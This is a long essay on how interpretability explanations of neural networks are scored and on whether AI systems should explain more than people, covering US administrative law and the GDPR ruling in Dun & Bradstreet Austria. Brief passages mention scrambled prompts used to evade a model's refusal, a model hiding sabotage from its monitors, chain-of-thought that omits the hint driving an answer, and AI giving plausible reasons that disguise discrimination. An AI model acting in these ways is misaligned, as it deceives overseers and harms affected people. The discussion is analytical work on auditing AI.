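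Such tests are weaker in some ways than they look. Ameisen and colleagues note that when they hold attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so only the indirect effects test it. They also often have to push a feature well below zero, rather than switch it off, to change the output. More systematic checks gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching it off was 0.72. But when they disturbed the original model and the replacement in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later and then diverged over the following layers.

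Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify. The estimate is a success rate for the method, based on the researchers' own judgement about prompts they chose, and not the share of Claude's behaviour that has been explained. They describe the published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

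### How the graph scores treat errors

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. *Completeness*, a local measure, is the fraction of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to those with more influence on the output. (It is unrelated to the completeness ratio for economic models.) The *replacement score*, a global measure, is the fraction of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

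Suppose a graph is a chain of five steps, and each step gets 90 per cent of its input from readable nodes and the rest from an error node. Its completeness is 0.9, but its replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because the unexplained part grows at every step. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more partial credit than the replacement score.

Researchers have since calculated these scores for other models and other kinds of feature. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a public software library for building such replacement models, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a new way of dividing a fixed number of active features among the layers.

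| Study | Features used | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | Trained separately for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, same prompt | Trained across layers | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge*, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Trained across layers | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, 100 prompts | 289 active per token | 0.578 | 0.889 |
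| *Cross-Layer TopK*, 100 prompts | 360 active per token | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The replacement score can be raised simply by letting more features be active, so the table is not a ranking of how well people understand these models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the method with the worst reconstruction error came second on this score, and the paper attributes this to its 452 active features per token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which the "replacement" consists of all the model's own neurons, left in place. The score is then a perfect 1.0, although nobody understands the model any better. With a realistic number of active units, one family of trained features scored higher than a selection of the model's own neurons, but another did not.

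The scores also depend on the prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured both scores on 300 conversations and found that they rose with conversation length. Longer conversations may spread the model's calculation over more features, or the original tokens may matter less in them, but the paper leaves the reason to future work. The higher scores probably don't mean that people understand a model better on a six-turn conversation than on a two-turn one.

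Neither score penalises a graph for omitting how the model determined which tokens to attend to. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that depended on attention, which the method copies from the original model without explaining it.

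A readable graph also has to be small, and removing nodes lowers the scores. For a prompt about the acronym of an invented security group, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. These figures are a practical version of Rao's curve of the lowest possible error at each level of complexity, but nobody knows whether these graphs are the best possible for their size. Even a small graph takes time to read. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that an experienced analyst needs about two hours for one prompt.

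### Switching off the rest of the network

Other researchers work with the network's own parts instead of a replacement. Their explanation is a *circuit*, a subset of the parts thought to do a particular job. To test it, they disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

One well-known task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model should give "Mary" a higher score than "John", and the average gap between the two scores measures its performance. According to *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, also on LessWrong, Wang and colleagues called a circuit faithful if

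|F(C) − F(M)|

is small, where F(M) is the performance of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit alone.

This measure compares averages, so errors can cancel. Suppose the full model scores the right name 3 points above the wrong one on every sentence, while the circuit scores it 6 points above on half the sentences and scores the two names equally on the rest. Both average 3 points, so the measure shows no difference, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on any sentence. Comparing the two outputs sentence by sentence would reveal the mismatch.

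In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each group of neurons in an image classifier contributed to the output, rather than how active the neurons were. They found sets of groups that tend to contribute together. Removing the 2 per cent of groups that the method ranked highest for black widow spiders greatly reduced the network's accuracy on pictures of them and barely affected its accuracy on other pictures. Keeping only the selected groups left a network that could recognise black widows and nothing else.

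The removal test is more convincing than the keep-only test. Accuracy on a category is the share of its pictures that the network labels correctly, so a damaged network that labelled every picture "black widow" would also pass the keep-only test, but it would fail the removal test, which requires the network to still recognise everything else.

The result of any such test depends on how the experimenter disables a part. She can set its activity to zero, set it to the part's average over many inputs, or copy in its activity from a different input. Suppose one part of the bank's network adds 18 points for a high income and 6 for a low one, a second part adds 5 points to every application, and approval requires 20. High earners get 23 points and low earners get 11. An explanation that names only the income part scores badly if the experimenter sets the second part to zero, because high earners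 then get 18 points and are all rejected. If she sets it to its average, which is 5, every decision stays the same and the explanation gets a perfect score.

Zeroing the second part tests whether income alone can produce an approval, while averaging it tests whether income accounts for the difference between one applicant and another. Someone asking why might have either contrast in mind, so neither choice is wrong. But a score is often published as a single number, even though small choices affect it. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Joseph Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how experimenters disabled the parts.

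The result also depends on whether the experimenter starts from a normal run and corrupts one part, or starts from a corrupted run and restores one part. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, as with the applicant whose debts and short work history were each enough for a refusal, corrupting one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Restoring one brings the output back, so both look important. If the network needs both parts, corrupting one removes the output, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recommends combining the two tests, which together can distinguish these cases from a third, in which the parts' effects add up.

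In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed *causal scrubbing*, an early attempt to make the choice of substitute less arbitrary by basing it on the explanation. Suppose the hypothesis is that certain neurons in the bank's network represent only whether an income is high. The experimenter may then replace those neurons' activity on one high earner's file with their activity on any other high earner's file, and if the hypothesis is right, the verdict should not change. If a part of the network is irrelevant under the hypothesis, she may copy its activity from any file. She makes all the permitted swaps together, over many files, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

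This tests both which parts matter and what they are supposed to represent. But it can't distinguish between two hypotheses that permit the same swaps, even if they describe the calculation differently, and errors can again cancel out in the average and go unnoticed.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which circuit, or subset of a language model's parts, best approximates the model's full output at each circuit size. It found that a small circuit, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the top of the model's output distribution, meaning the most likely next tokens. A small circuit can therefore do well on a score that counts only those tokens and still get the unlikely ones wrong. These errors may not matter to someone predicting the model's usual answer, but they matter to a safety tester who wants to know what the model produces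 once in ten thousand attempts.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect score on all these tests might not identify how a network works. The bank's rule approves applicants who have a high income and either no past default or a guarantor. A network could first check that the applicant has either no past default or a guarantor, and then check for a high income. Or it could check separately for high earners without a default and high earners with a guarantor, and approve anyone in either group. The two methods give the same verdict on all eight possible files, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them.

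Intervening on a network's intermediate steps may not be enough to tell competing explanations of its behaviour apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of whether they correctly predicted the effects of interventions on the network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

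These were toy networks, and a large model that has to handle varied inputs may have fewer rival explanations. But nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large model, so a researcher who finds one with a high score doesn't know how many others would score just as high.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist may study an organ, its cells or the molecules in them, and none of these levels is the only real mechanism. They argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

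This answer works well when the explanations describe different levels, because they can then all be true. It works less well for the two accounts of the bank's network, which disagree about what the network calculates to reach its decision. An engineer who plans to disable the check for guarantors needs to know which account is right. The purpose can show which disagreements matter, but someone still has to settle those by experiment.

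### What a label covers

A score for a graph or a circuit shows how much work its parts do. It doesn't show that people have understood the parts, which depends on the labels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, measured how well labels fit the neurons of a network that recognises places. Their labels combine up to three concepts, as in "cat or dog, and brown". For each neuron, they compared the areas of a picture where it was active with the areas that fitted the label, using

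shared area / area covered by either.

Suppose a neuron is active over 100 pixels and its label fits 100 pixels, with 20 pixels in common. The label covers 20 per cent of the neuron's activity, and the overlap is 20 of the 180 pixels in either set, or 11 per cent.

The study divided each neuron's activity into five ranges, from weak to strong, and labelled each range separately. Labels based on human annotations covered 35 per cent of the activity in the weakest range and only 18 per cent in the strongest, where the average overlap was 7 per cent. A label that a reader would naturally take as a neuron's meaning therefore left out most of what the neuron responded to. Some of the mismatch may come from blur, because the neurons' activity maps are coarser than the pictures and have to be stretched to fit them. Longer labels could cover more, but they would be harder to understand.

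Sparse features are easier to label than neurons, but Ameisen and colleagues say that their interpretations are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active. One feature that they grouped under "Michael Jordan" responded more strongly to the word "synergy". They also found no feature that was active on all twelve of the prompts they wrote for Claude to complete with the word "during", although many features seemed to fit the label "say 'during'". They could check arithmetic features more strictly, by testing them on every sum of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled numerous features when they relied on examples of text. Nobody can test every case of refusal or flattery in this way.

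Another uncertainty is that the scores are averages over ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues calculated theirs on 260 short passages from a standard collection. When they gave Claude a request for malicious software with its letters scrambled, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. People use unusual inputs like this to try to get around a model's safeguards, so an average score from ordinary text is a poor guide to the most worrying cases.

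### Scores as rankings

The scores are still useful, because a measure can rank two explanations without showing how close either is to the whole truth. On the same prompt and model, features trained across layers had a replacement score of 0.61 and those trained layer by layer had 0.37, which is a good reason to prefer the first kind for tracing an answer back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use their scores to guide improvements and to find prompts that the method handles badly, and don't treat them as quantities to maximise. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) offers a precise format for comparing claims about which routes through a network matter, and expresses the hope that even very incomplete explanations will help people find inputs that make a model fail.

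To rank two explanations fairly, an experimenter should disable parts of the network in the same way for both, use the same inputs, and compare explanations of similar size, since a larger one has an advantage. The test should also match the purpose. A bank that wants to tell applicants what would change its decision can rank explanations by how well they predict the model's output when an applicant's file is altered. An auditor who has to rule out a hidden rule about a few rare files can't rely on that ranking, because even the top-ranked explanation may have missed the rule.

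## Whether AI systems should have to explain more than people do

A bank can rerun and inspect its model but not its loan officer, whom it normally asks only for his reasons. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that people apply a double standard if they demand to see the inner workings of an AI system but accept a few sentences from an official. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

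1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI systems should be more transparent.

Evidence that people often misstate the causes of their decisions supports the first premise. Zerilli and colleagues add examples from the courts, where one might expect reasons to be most reliable. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then search the precedents for support. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, although nobody can inspect how the judge formed that view.

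Despite this, people let judges and officials decide important matters, which is the basis for the second premise. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, and object only to the form some people want it to take. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee opposed using any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks.

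The first premise is more general than the evidence supports. Renters reported quite accurately how much weight they gave each attribute, and magistrates apparently did not. The accuracy of language models' reports also varied widely between tests. A person may therefore be more transparent than a model about some decisions and less transparent about others.

### Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals

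Zerilli and colleagues want people and machines to give the same kind of explanation, which they describe using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain what something does by its physics, or by its design, as when a child works a video recorder by knowing what the buttons are for. We can also adopt what Dennett calls the *intentional stance* and treat the thing as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, we might explain that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Describing her neurons would not help someone who asked why she stayed at home.

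For a model, the equivalent explanation is a statement of which facts counted and what would have changed the result. Zerilli and colleagues take car insurance examples from work by Reuben Binns and others. A customer might learn that his night driving counted against him, or that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of his driving had been at night.

This standard is demanding because Dennett lets us ascribe beliefs and goals to something only if that helps us predict what it will do. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, reports that Zerilli later proposed a similar test: explanations of a model's decisions should predict its outputs at least as well as people's reasons predict their decisions. Peters knew of no study that had compared the two, though a bank could run the same simulatability test on its officer and its model.

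### Why people ask less of a judge than of an algorithm

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people ask more of AI because they overestimate how transparent other people are. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested a similar idea in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), drawing on the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it in detail. They then notice gaps in their understanding and rate it lower. Researchers have found the illusion with mechanical devices, natural phenomena and public policies. Keil attributed it to people confusing what a thing does with how it does it.

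Bonezzi and colleagues ran three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Participants read about either a person or an algorithm doing the job of a judge estimating whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews or a radiologist reading scans. Half of them immediately rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The others first had to explain it in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something.

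| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm doing the judge's job | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm doing the recruiter's job | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm doing the radiologist's job | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

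Participants who had not yet explained anything rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among participants who had given an explanation, the gap was only 0.19. For the recruiter, a gap of 0.80 remained after participants gave an explanation, so people may really know more about recruiters than about the software that replaces them.

Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves, and assume that a human decision-maker does the same. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and others that ordinary people find it very difficult. The first group's understanding of the judge fell by 1.38 points when they had to explain his method, and the second group's by 0.48. The corresponding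 figures for the algorithm, 0.72 and 0.91, did not differ significantly. Asking people to list how they differed from a radiologist also reduced the illusion about radiologists, from 1.06 points to 0.36.

The ratings measure how well people feel they understand, and a lower rating after explaining doesn't prove the higher one was wrong. For example, people can often predict which candidate a recruiter will like without being able to describe how recruiters decide. The participants also knew nothing about the particular judge or algorithm, so the results may not hold when people know something about how a decision-maker works.

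In three further experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Even if the illusion explains this, we still don't know which demand is right. People who discover how little they understand judges could reasonably demand less transparency from algorithms or more from judges. Zerilli and colleagues' call for consistency is compatible with either response.

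### Design faults and unrecognisable features

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are sometimes not enough. They want a higher standard for algorithms when a system's design is at fault, and also when the system works properly but nothing inside it corresponds to a belief that people would recognise.

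Their example of a design fault is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A sensor on the Boeing 737 Max sent the wrong angle for the aircraft, so an automatic stability system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was pointing too high and "decided" to correct it. But this explanation leaves out that the designers had made the system rely heavily on a single sensor, which anyone trying to prevent another crash would need to know.

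Günther and Kasirzadeh build a general argument on this case. Zerilli and colleagues agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Engineers can usually examine and change an algorithm's design, but people can do little of either with a brain, so more transparency is feasible for algorithms. Developers are also more responsible for how their algorithms work than anyone is for how another person's brain works.

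The crash shows that investigators need to know about a system's design, but a refused loan applicant has a different question. Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with what to tell the people a decision affects, so each side could be right about a different audience. Sheh and Monteath think the requirement depends on the explanation's purpose. When someone uses an explanation to correct faults, predict what a critical system will do or hold people to account, they think it is vital to know whether the explanation reflects the underlying decision or only fits the observed behaviour.

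The example is also an easy one, because the stability system followed rules that engineers had written. An engineer can read a neural network's layers and connections just as easily, but even specialists often can't trace why a network such as Claude gave a particular answer. For the systems in dispute, then, much less extra transparency may be feasible than the crash suggests.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other situation involves an imaginary network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixel values. One of its internal features might be

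x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅,

where each x is the colour of one pixel. No belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. It may be true that the network would have given a different answer if the second pixel had been blue, but knowing this would hardly help anyone predict its answer for another picture. By Dennett's test, it isn't an explanation in terms of beliefs at all. A separate program might supply a more familiar approximation, but nobody could verify that it matched what the network did. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only an explanation of the design remains.

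There is a good objection to the idea that a network's behaviour can always be explained in terms of beliefs. But a formula would leave most people no wiser, so it is hard to see what they would gain from a right to it. If a decision matters, perhaps nobody should use a network that only a formula can explain, or its users should rely on extensive testing. Many models are also less opaque than this. A credit model's inputs are things like income and debt, and researchers have found recognisable concepts inside language models, although the labels for these concepts often fit loosely.

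### Unfamiliar ways of going wrong

Hill is willing to grant that people and AI systems are equally opaque, but argues that whether we should worry depends on what the hidden processes might lead to. In people, Hill says, these processes are "stable, uniform across humans, and safe". AI systems develop quickly, from different data and for different goals, so their hidden processes are more varied and less predictable.

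Hill's extreme example is Nick Bostrom's warning that an AI might fulfil its instructions in some strange way and turn the universe into paper clips, an outcome no judge's intuition would lead to. A more ordinary example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an AI system might discriminate in new ways and hide them. If it also gave the kind of plausible reasons people give, those reasons would help disguise the discrimination.

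Hill doesn't regard this as a double standard, because the same test applies to everyone. If new kinds of human appeared who changed as fast as AI systems do and were as indifferent to our concerns as AI might be, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either.

The inference is sound. Two unlabelled bottles are equally opaque, but it is reasonable to worry more about one from a chemistry laboratory than one from a kitchen. Whether a particular AI system is more dangerous than a person is a question of fact, and Hill is generous in calling people's hidden processes safe and uniform. Hidden prejudice has done much harm, and the factor that best predicted bail decisions differed from one magistrate to another. A simple credit model that nobody has changed for five years may be more stable than the officers it replaced, and under Hill's test it would then have less to explain than they did.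 A new language model that can hide sabotage from its monitors when testers tell it to would have more to explain than a person.

The test also affects what kind of transparency to ask for. More human-style reasons would not address Hill's concern, because those reasons might conceal the danger. Someone would have to inspect the system or test how it behaves in unusual cases.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

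Peters challenges the claim that people and AI systems are equally opaque. She argues that someone who gives a reason for a decision also commits herself to acting on that reason. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience can expect criticism if she then ignores the same gap in another's CV, so she has a motive to be consistent. Even if inexperience played no part in the first rejection, it may help to cause later ones. Peters calls this function of reasons *regulative*. Because of it, an inaccurate explanation of one decision can still be a useful guide to the next.

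An explanation of an opaque model usually comes from a second program, which has no effect on the model. Suppose a model predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and ethnicity correlates with age in the records. The second program may then cite age instead. Because of the correlation, some predictions of the model's output based on that explanation will be right, but the explanation will remain wrong until a programmer notices. By contrast, a parole officer who wrongly cited age would tend to give age more weight in future.

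Some of the evidence comes from follow-ups to the choice blindness experiments. In one, participants who had explained why they chose a face they hadn't actually chosen tended to pick that face when they chose again. In another, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about which side of a policy question they had supported. Many didn't notice, and the change in their attitudes lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons. But Taya and colleagues found that the effect of explaining a choice of face had largely disappeared after about two weeks.

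These results show people sticking to a choice or an opinion, which is not quite the same as sticking to a reason. If someone says she chose a face because of its smile, we would test whether she sticks to that reason by seeing if she then prefers other smiling faces.

Peters also infers that people usually live up to the reasons they give, because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. But inconsistency is hard to notice unless someone compares many decisions, and a refused applicant normally sees only her own. Dhami's study of magistrates is a better test. If giving reasons gradually brought decisions into line with them, longer-serving magistrates should have described their own policies more accurately, but they did not. This doesn't refute Peters, who claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a model's, but courts are one of the places where Peters expects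 a strong effect.

An expert's intuitions may also come from a better source than a model's. A doctor can make a correct diagnosis without remembering the reasons she learned as a student, because practice has turned them into habit. Her judgement is opaque, but it rests on reasons that other doctors have examined. Peters accepts that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

When giving a reason does commit a person to following it in later decisions, the benefit goes mainly to later applicants, because the first applicant still has a false account of why she was refused. A bank can also make a model follow the reasons it states. It can use a model so simple that the stated rule is the whole model, or it can retrain the model and test whether it now follows the stated reason. Peters compares one person with one opaque system, leaving out simple models and combinations of models and people.

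Inaccurate reasons may also be useful to the person who gives them. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) notes that habits, instincts and social norms cause much of what people do, and that these can contain useful information people have never put into words. Cushman argues that people make this information available for later reasoning when they invent beliefs and desires that would have made an action rational, and then adopt them. Suppose a loan officer has become wary of restaurants because several failed early in his career. He turns one down out of habit and explains that restaurants are risky. He didn't consult that belief when he decided, but it may be true, and he can use it when a hotel applies.

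Cushman calls this a useful fiction. Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate, and Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how well established the phenomenon is. Even if Cushman is right, his theory is about what the officer gains, and it gives the restaurant's owner no reason to believe that the officer's explanation states the real cause of the refusal.

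### What "why did you say that?" asks for

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) argues that people who criticise language models for failing to explain themselves have misunderstood the question "Why did you say that?" Someone who asks it usually wants reasons that, if true, would make the answer make sense. They don't expect a record of the activity in a network, just as nobody expects a person to describe her neurons. Language models can supply such reasons, and Choi counts them as correct if they fit the subject. By this standard, "I carried the one" is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, although Claude used a different method to add them.

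*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that plausible reasons are useful for suggesting hypotheses or communicating a possible reason, but argues that plausibility doesn't make them explanations of the decision.

Choi considers only two kinds of answer, a justification and a trace of the mechanism. But a refused applicant may want to know whether her income or her accent made the difference, which is a question about causes that can be answered without mentioning neurons or network activity. Choi is right that hardly anyone wants the trace, but it doesn't follow that a justification is enough.

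A justification is still useful, because an applicant can check it without knowing anything about the model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, recommends stating the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them. The applicant can then dispute the facts or the rules. But a bank may have a valid justification for every refusal and still treat people unequally. For example, a loan officer might enforce a rule against irregular incomes only when he dislikes the applicant. He could justify each refusal, and the unequal treatment would show only in a comparison with the people he approved.

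### Differences that could justify unequal standards

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager accused of discrimination can offer an innocent reason, and nobody can find out what he would have decided about the same applicant if she had been a man. Investigators can examine the data an algorithm learned from and the outcome its designers chose to predict, and they can rerun it with details of an application changed, such as the applicant's sex. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this works only if regulations require companies to keep the necessary records and make them available.

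Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had claimed that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Kleinberg and colleagues come close to claiming that they can be when it comes to proving discrimination. Their claim is a strong reason to ask more of a model than of a person, because it holds even if models' explanations of their own decisions are as poor as people's. But it supports asking for access and tests, not necessarily for longer explanations. The tests also need care, because changing only the race in an applicant's file won't reveal discrimination that works through her postcode.

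Scale is another possible difference, since one model may decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also affect everybody, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, whoever decides. This is reasonable, but a shared model can raise the stakes by making the same mistake everywhere. Suppose each of three banks wrongly refuses 5 per cent of creditworthy applicants. If their officers make mistakes independently, all three will refuse only about one such applicant in 8,000. If the banks use the same model, all three will refuse one in 20, even though each bank's error rate is the same as before. But the banks can correct a shared model once for everyone, which they can't do with hundreds of officers.

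Some argue that AI systems should be more transparent than people because nobody can punish them for mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need the threat of punishment because they have motives to behave badly that machines lack. But the company that uses a model may have such motives, and someone has to be able to find out whether its staff chose the data carelessly or ignored a known fault. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention that people also have a right to privacy, which models lack. That right would give a bank grounds not to scan its officers' brains to check their reasons, even if it could.

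A model's accuracy can be a reason to require less explanation for its decisions. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society may lose out if it holds accurate but inscrutable algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people. How much it loses depends on the requirement, because replacing a model with a simpler one might reduce accuracy, but rerunning the same model on altered files doesn't.

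People can fill in much of what another person leaves unsaid. If an officer tells an applicant that her income is too irregular, she can guess that a permanent job would help and that a gap of two weeks wouldn't matter. A model might treat two weeks without pay like a year without work, so it may have to explain more before she can predict its decisions as well as the officer's. But her guesses about the officer can be wrong too. Bonezzi and colleagues note that someone who is inclined to favour her own sex may expect a recruiter to do the same, and may trust an algorithm more as a result.

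## What laws and technical standards require of an explanation

Courts and legislators regulated explanations long before computers made decisions. Some of their rules require the causes of a decision, and others require a justification. The rules also differ in whom the explanation is for and whether anyone could find out that it was false. American courts have faced these questions in cases about government officials, whose stated reasons sometimes change after someone sues them.

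### Officials and their reasons

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, refused to let the managers of a utility company profit from shares they bought while the company was being reorganised. The Commission believed that earlier court decisions about managers' duties required this. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also offered a better reason, based on its experience of reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider it because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. The Commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result on the basis of that experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

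The Court applied the same rule in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Its acting head's stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. After a court found her explanation inadequate, her successor left the decision in place and added policy reasons. A narrow majority of the Supreme Court refused to consider the added reasons. The department could have explained its original reasons more fully or made a new decision, but it could not defend the old decision with new reasons. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that otherwise courts and litigants would have to "chase a moving target". Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule was meant to exclude arguments invented by lawyers, not an official statement by the head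 of the department.

American judges call reasons first given after a decision "post hoc rationalizations" and reject them because they are late, even if they were the true cause of the decision. They usually accept reasons given at the time without asking whether those were the true cause. A language model that writes a chain of thought before its answer would also pass this test of timing, although its reasoning may leave out a hint in the prompt that determined the answer.

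Courts normally refuse to investigate what caused an official's decision. *United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned the rates that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. A lower court had let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he reached his order, including how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that this questioning should never have been allowed, because a judge may not be examined in that way and an official who decides cases is due the same respect.

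Courts make an exception when there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce claimed he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his department had looked for another department to request it. The Court called his stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back. The judges accepted that officials may also have unstated reasons, but here the stated reason seemed to explain very little. The department's records contradicted it, so the judges could tell without anyone questioning the Secretary.

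The legal standard for human officials is therefore mostly a standard of justification. An official must state his reasons when he acts, for the public and any reviewing court, and the court checks whether those reasons support the decision. The court normally presumes that the stated reasons also caused the decision. The experiments on people who misstate their reasons suggest that questioning the official would be an unreliable check, since he might be sincere but wrong. But the rule does stop him from giving different reasons later. Peters argues that people who give reasons tend to hold themselves to them, and *Chenery* requires agencies to do so.

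These cases bind public agencies, so they wouldn't help an applicant turned down by a private bank. The European rules on automated decisions would help, and they require more than a justification.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

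For years it was unclear whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR's reference to an explanation of a decision is in a recital, which is part of the preamble, not in these articles. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) describes an intense debate in which some scholars thought the articles made automated decisions explainable and others found them too vague to put into practice.

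The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her creditworthiness. When she asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet added nothing, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, so CK went to court again.

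The second court found clear signs that the company's account was false. The information it had given CK, including the score, indicated that her credit was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert to work out what the company should tell her. The expert's list included the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information.

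The Court of Justice, which was interpreting the GDPR rather than deciding CK's case, held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since most people could not use either. But the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

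This standard concerns what actually caused the decision. The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one with equal weighting, the company must explain how it produced the real one. Showing that refusing CK was sensible, or describing a method the company might have used, would not be enough. The explanation is mainly meant to let her contest the decision, and she can't do that properly if the calculation she is given is not the one the company used.

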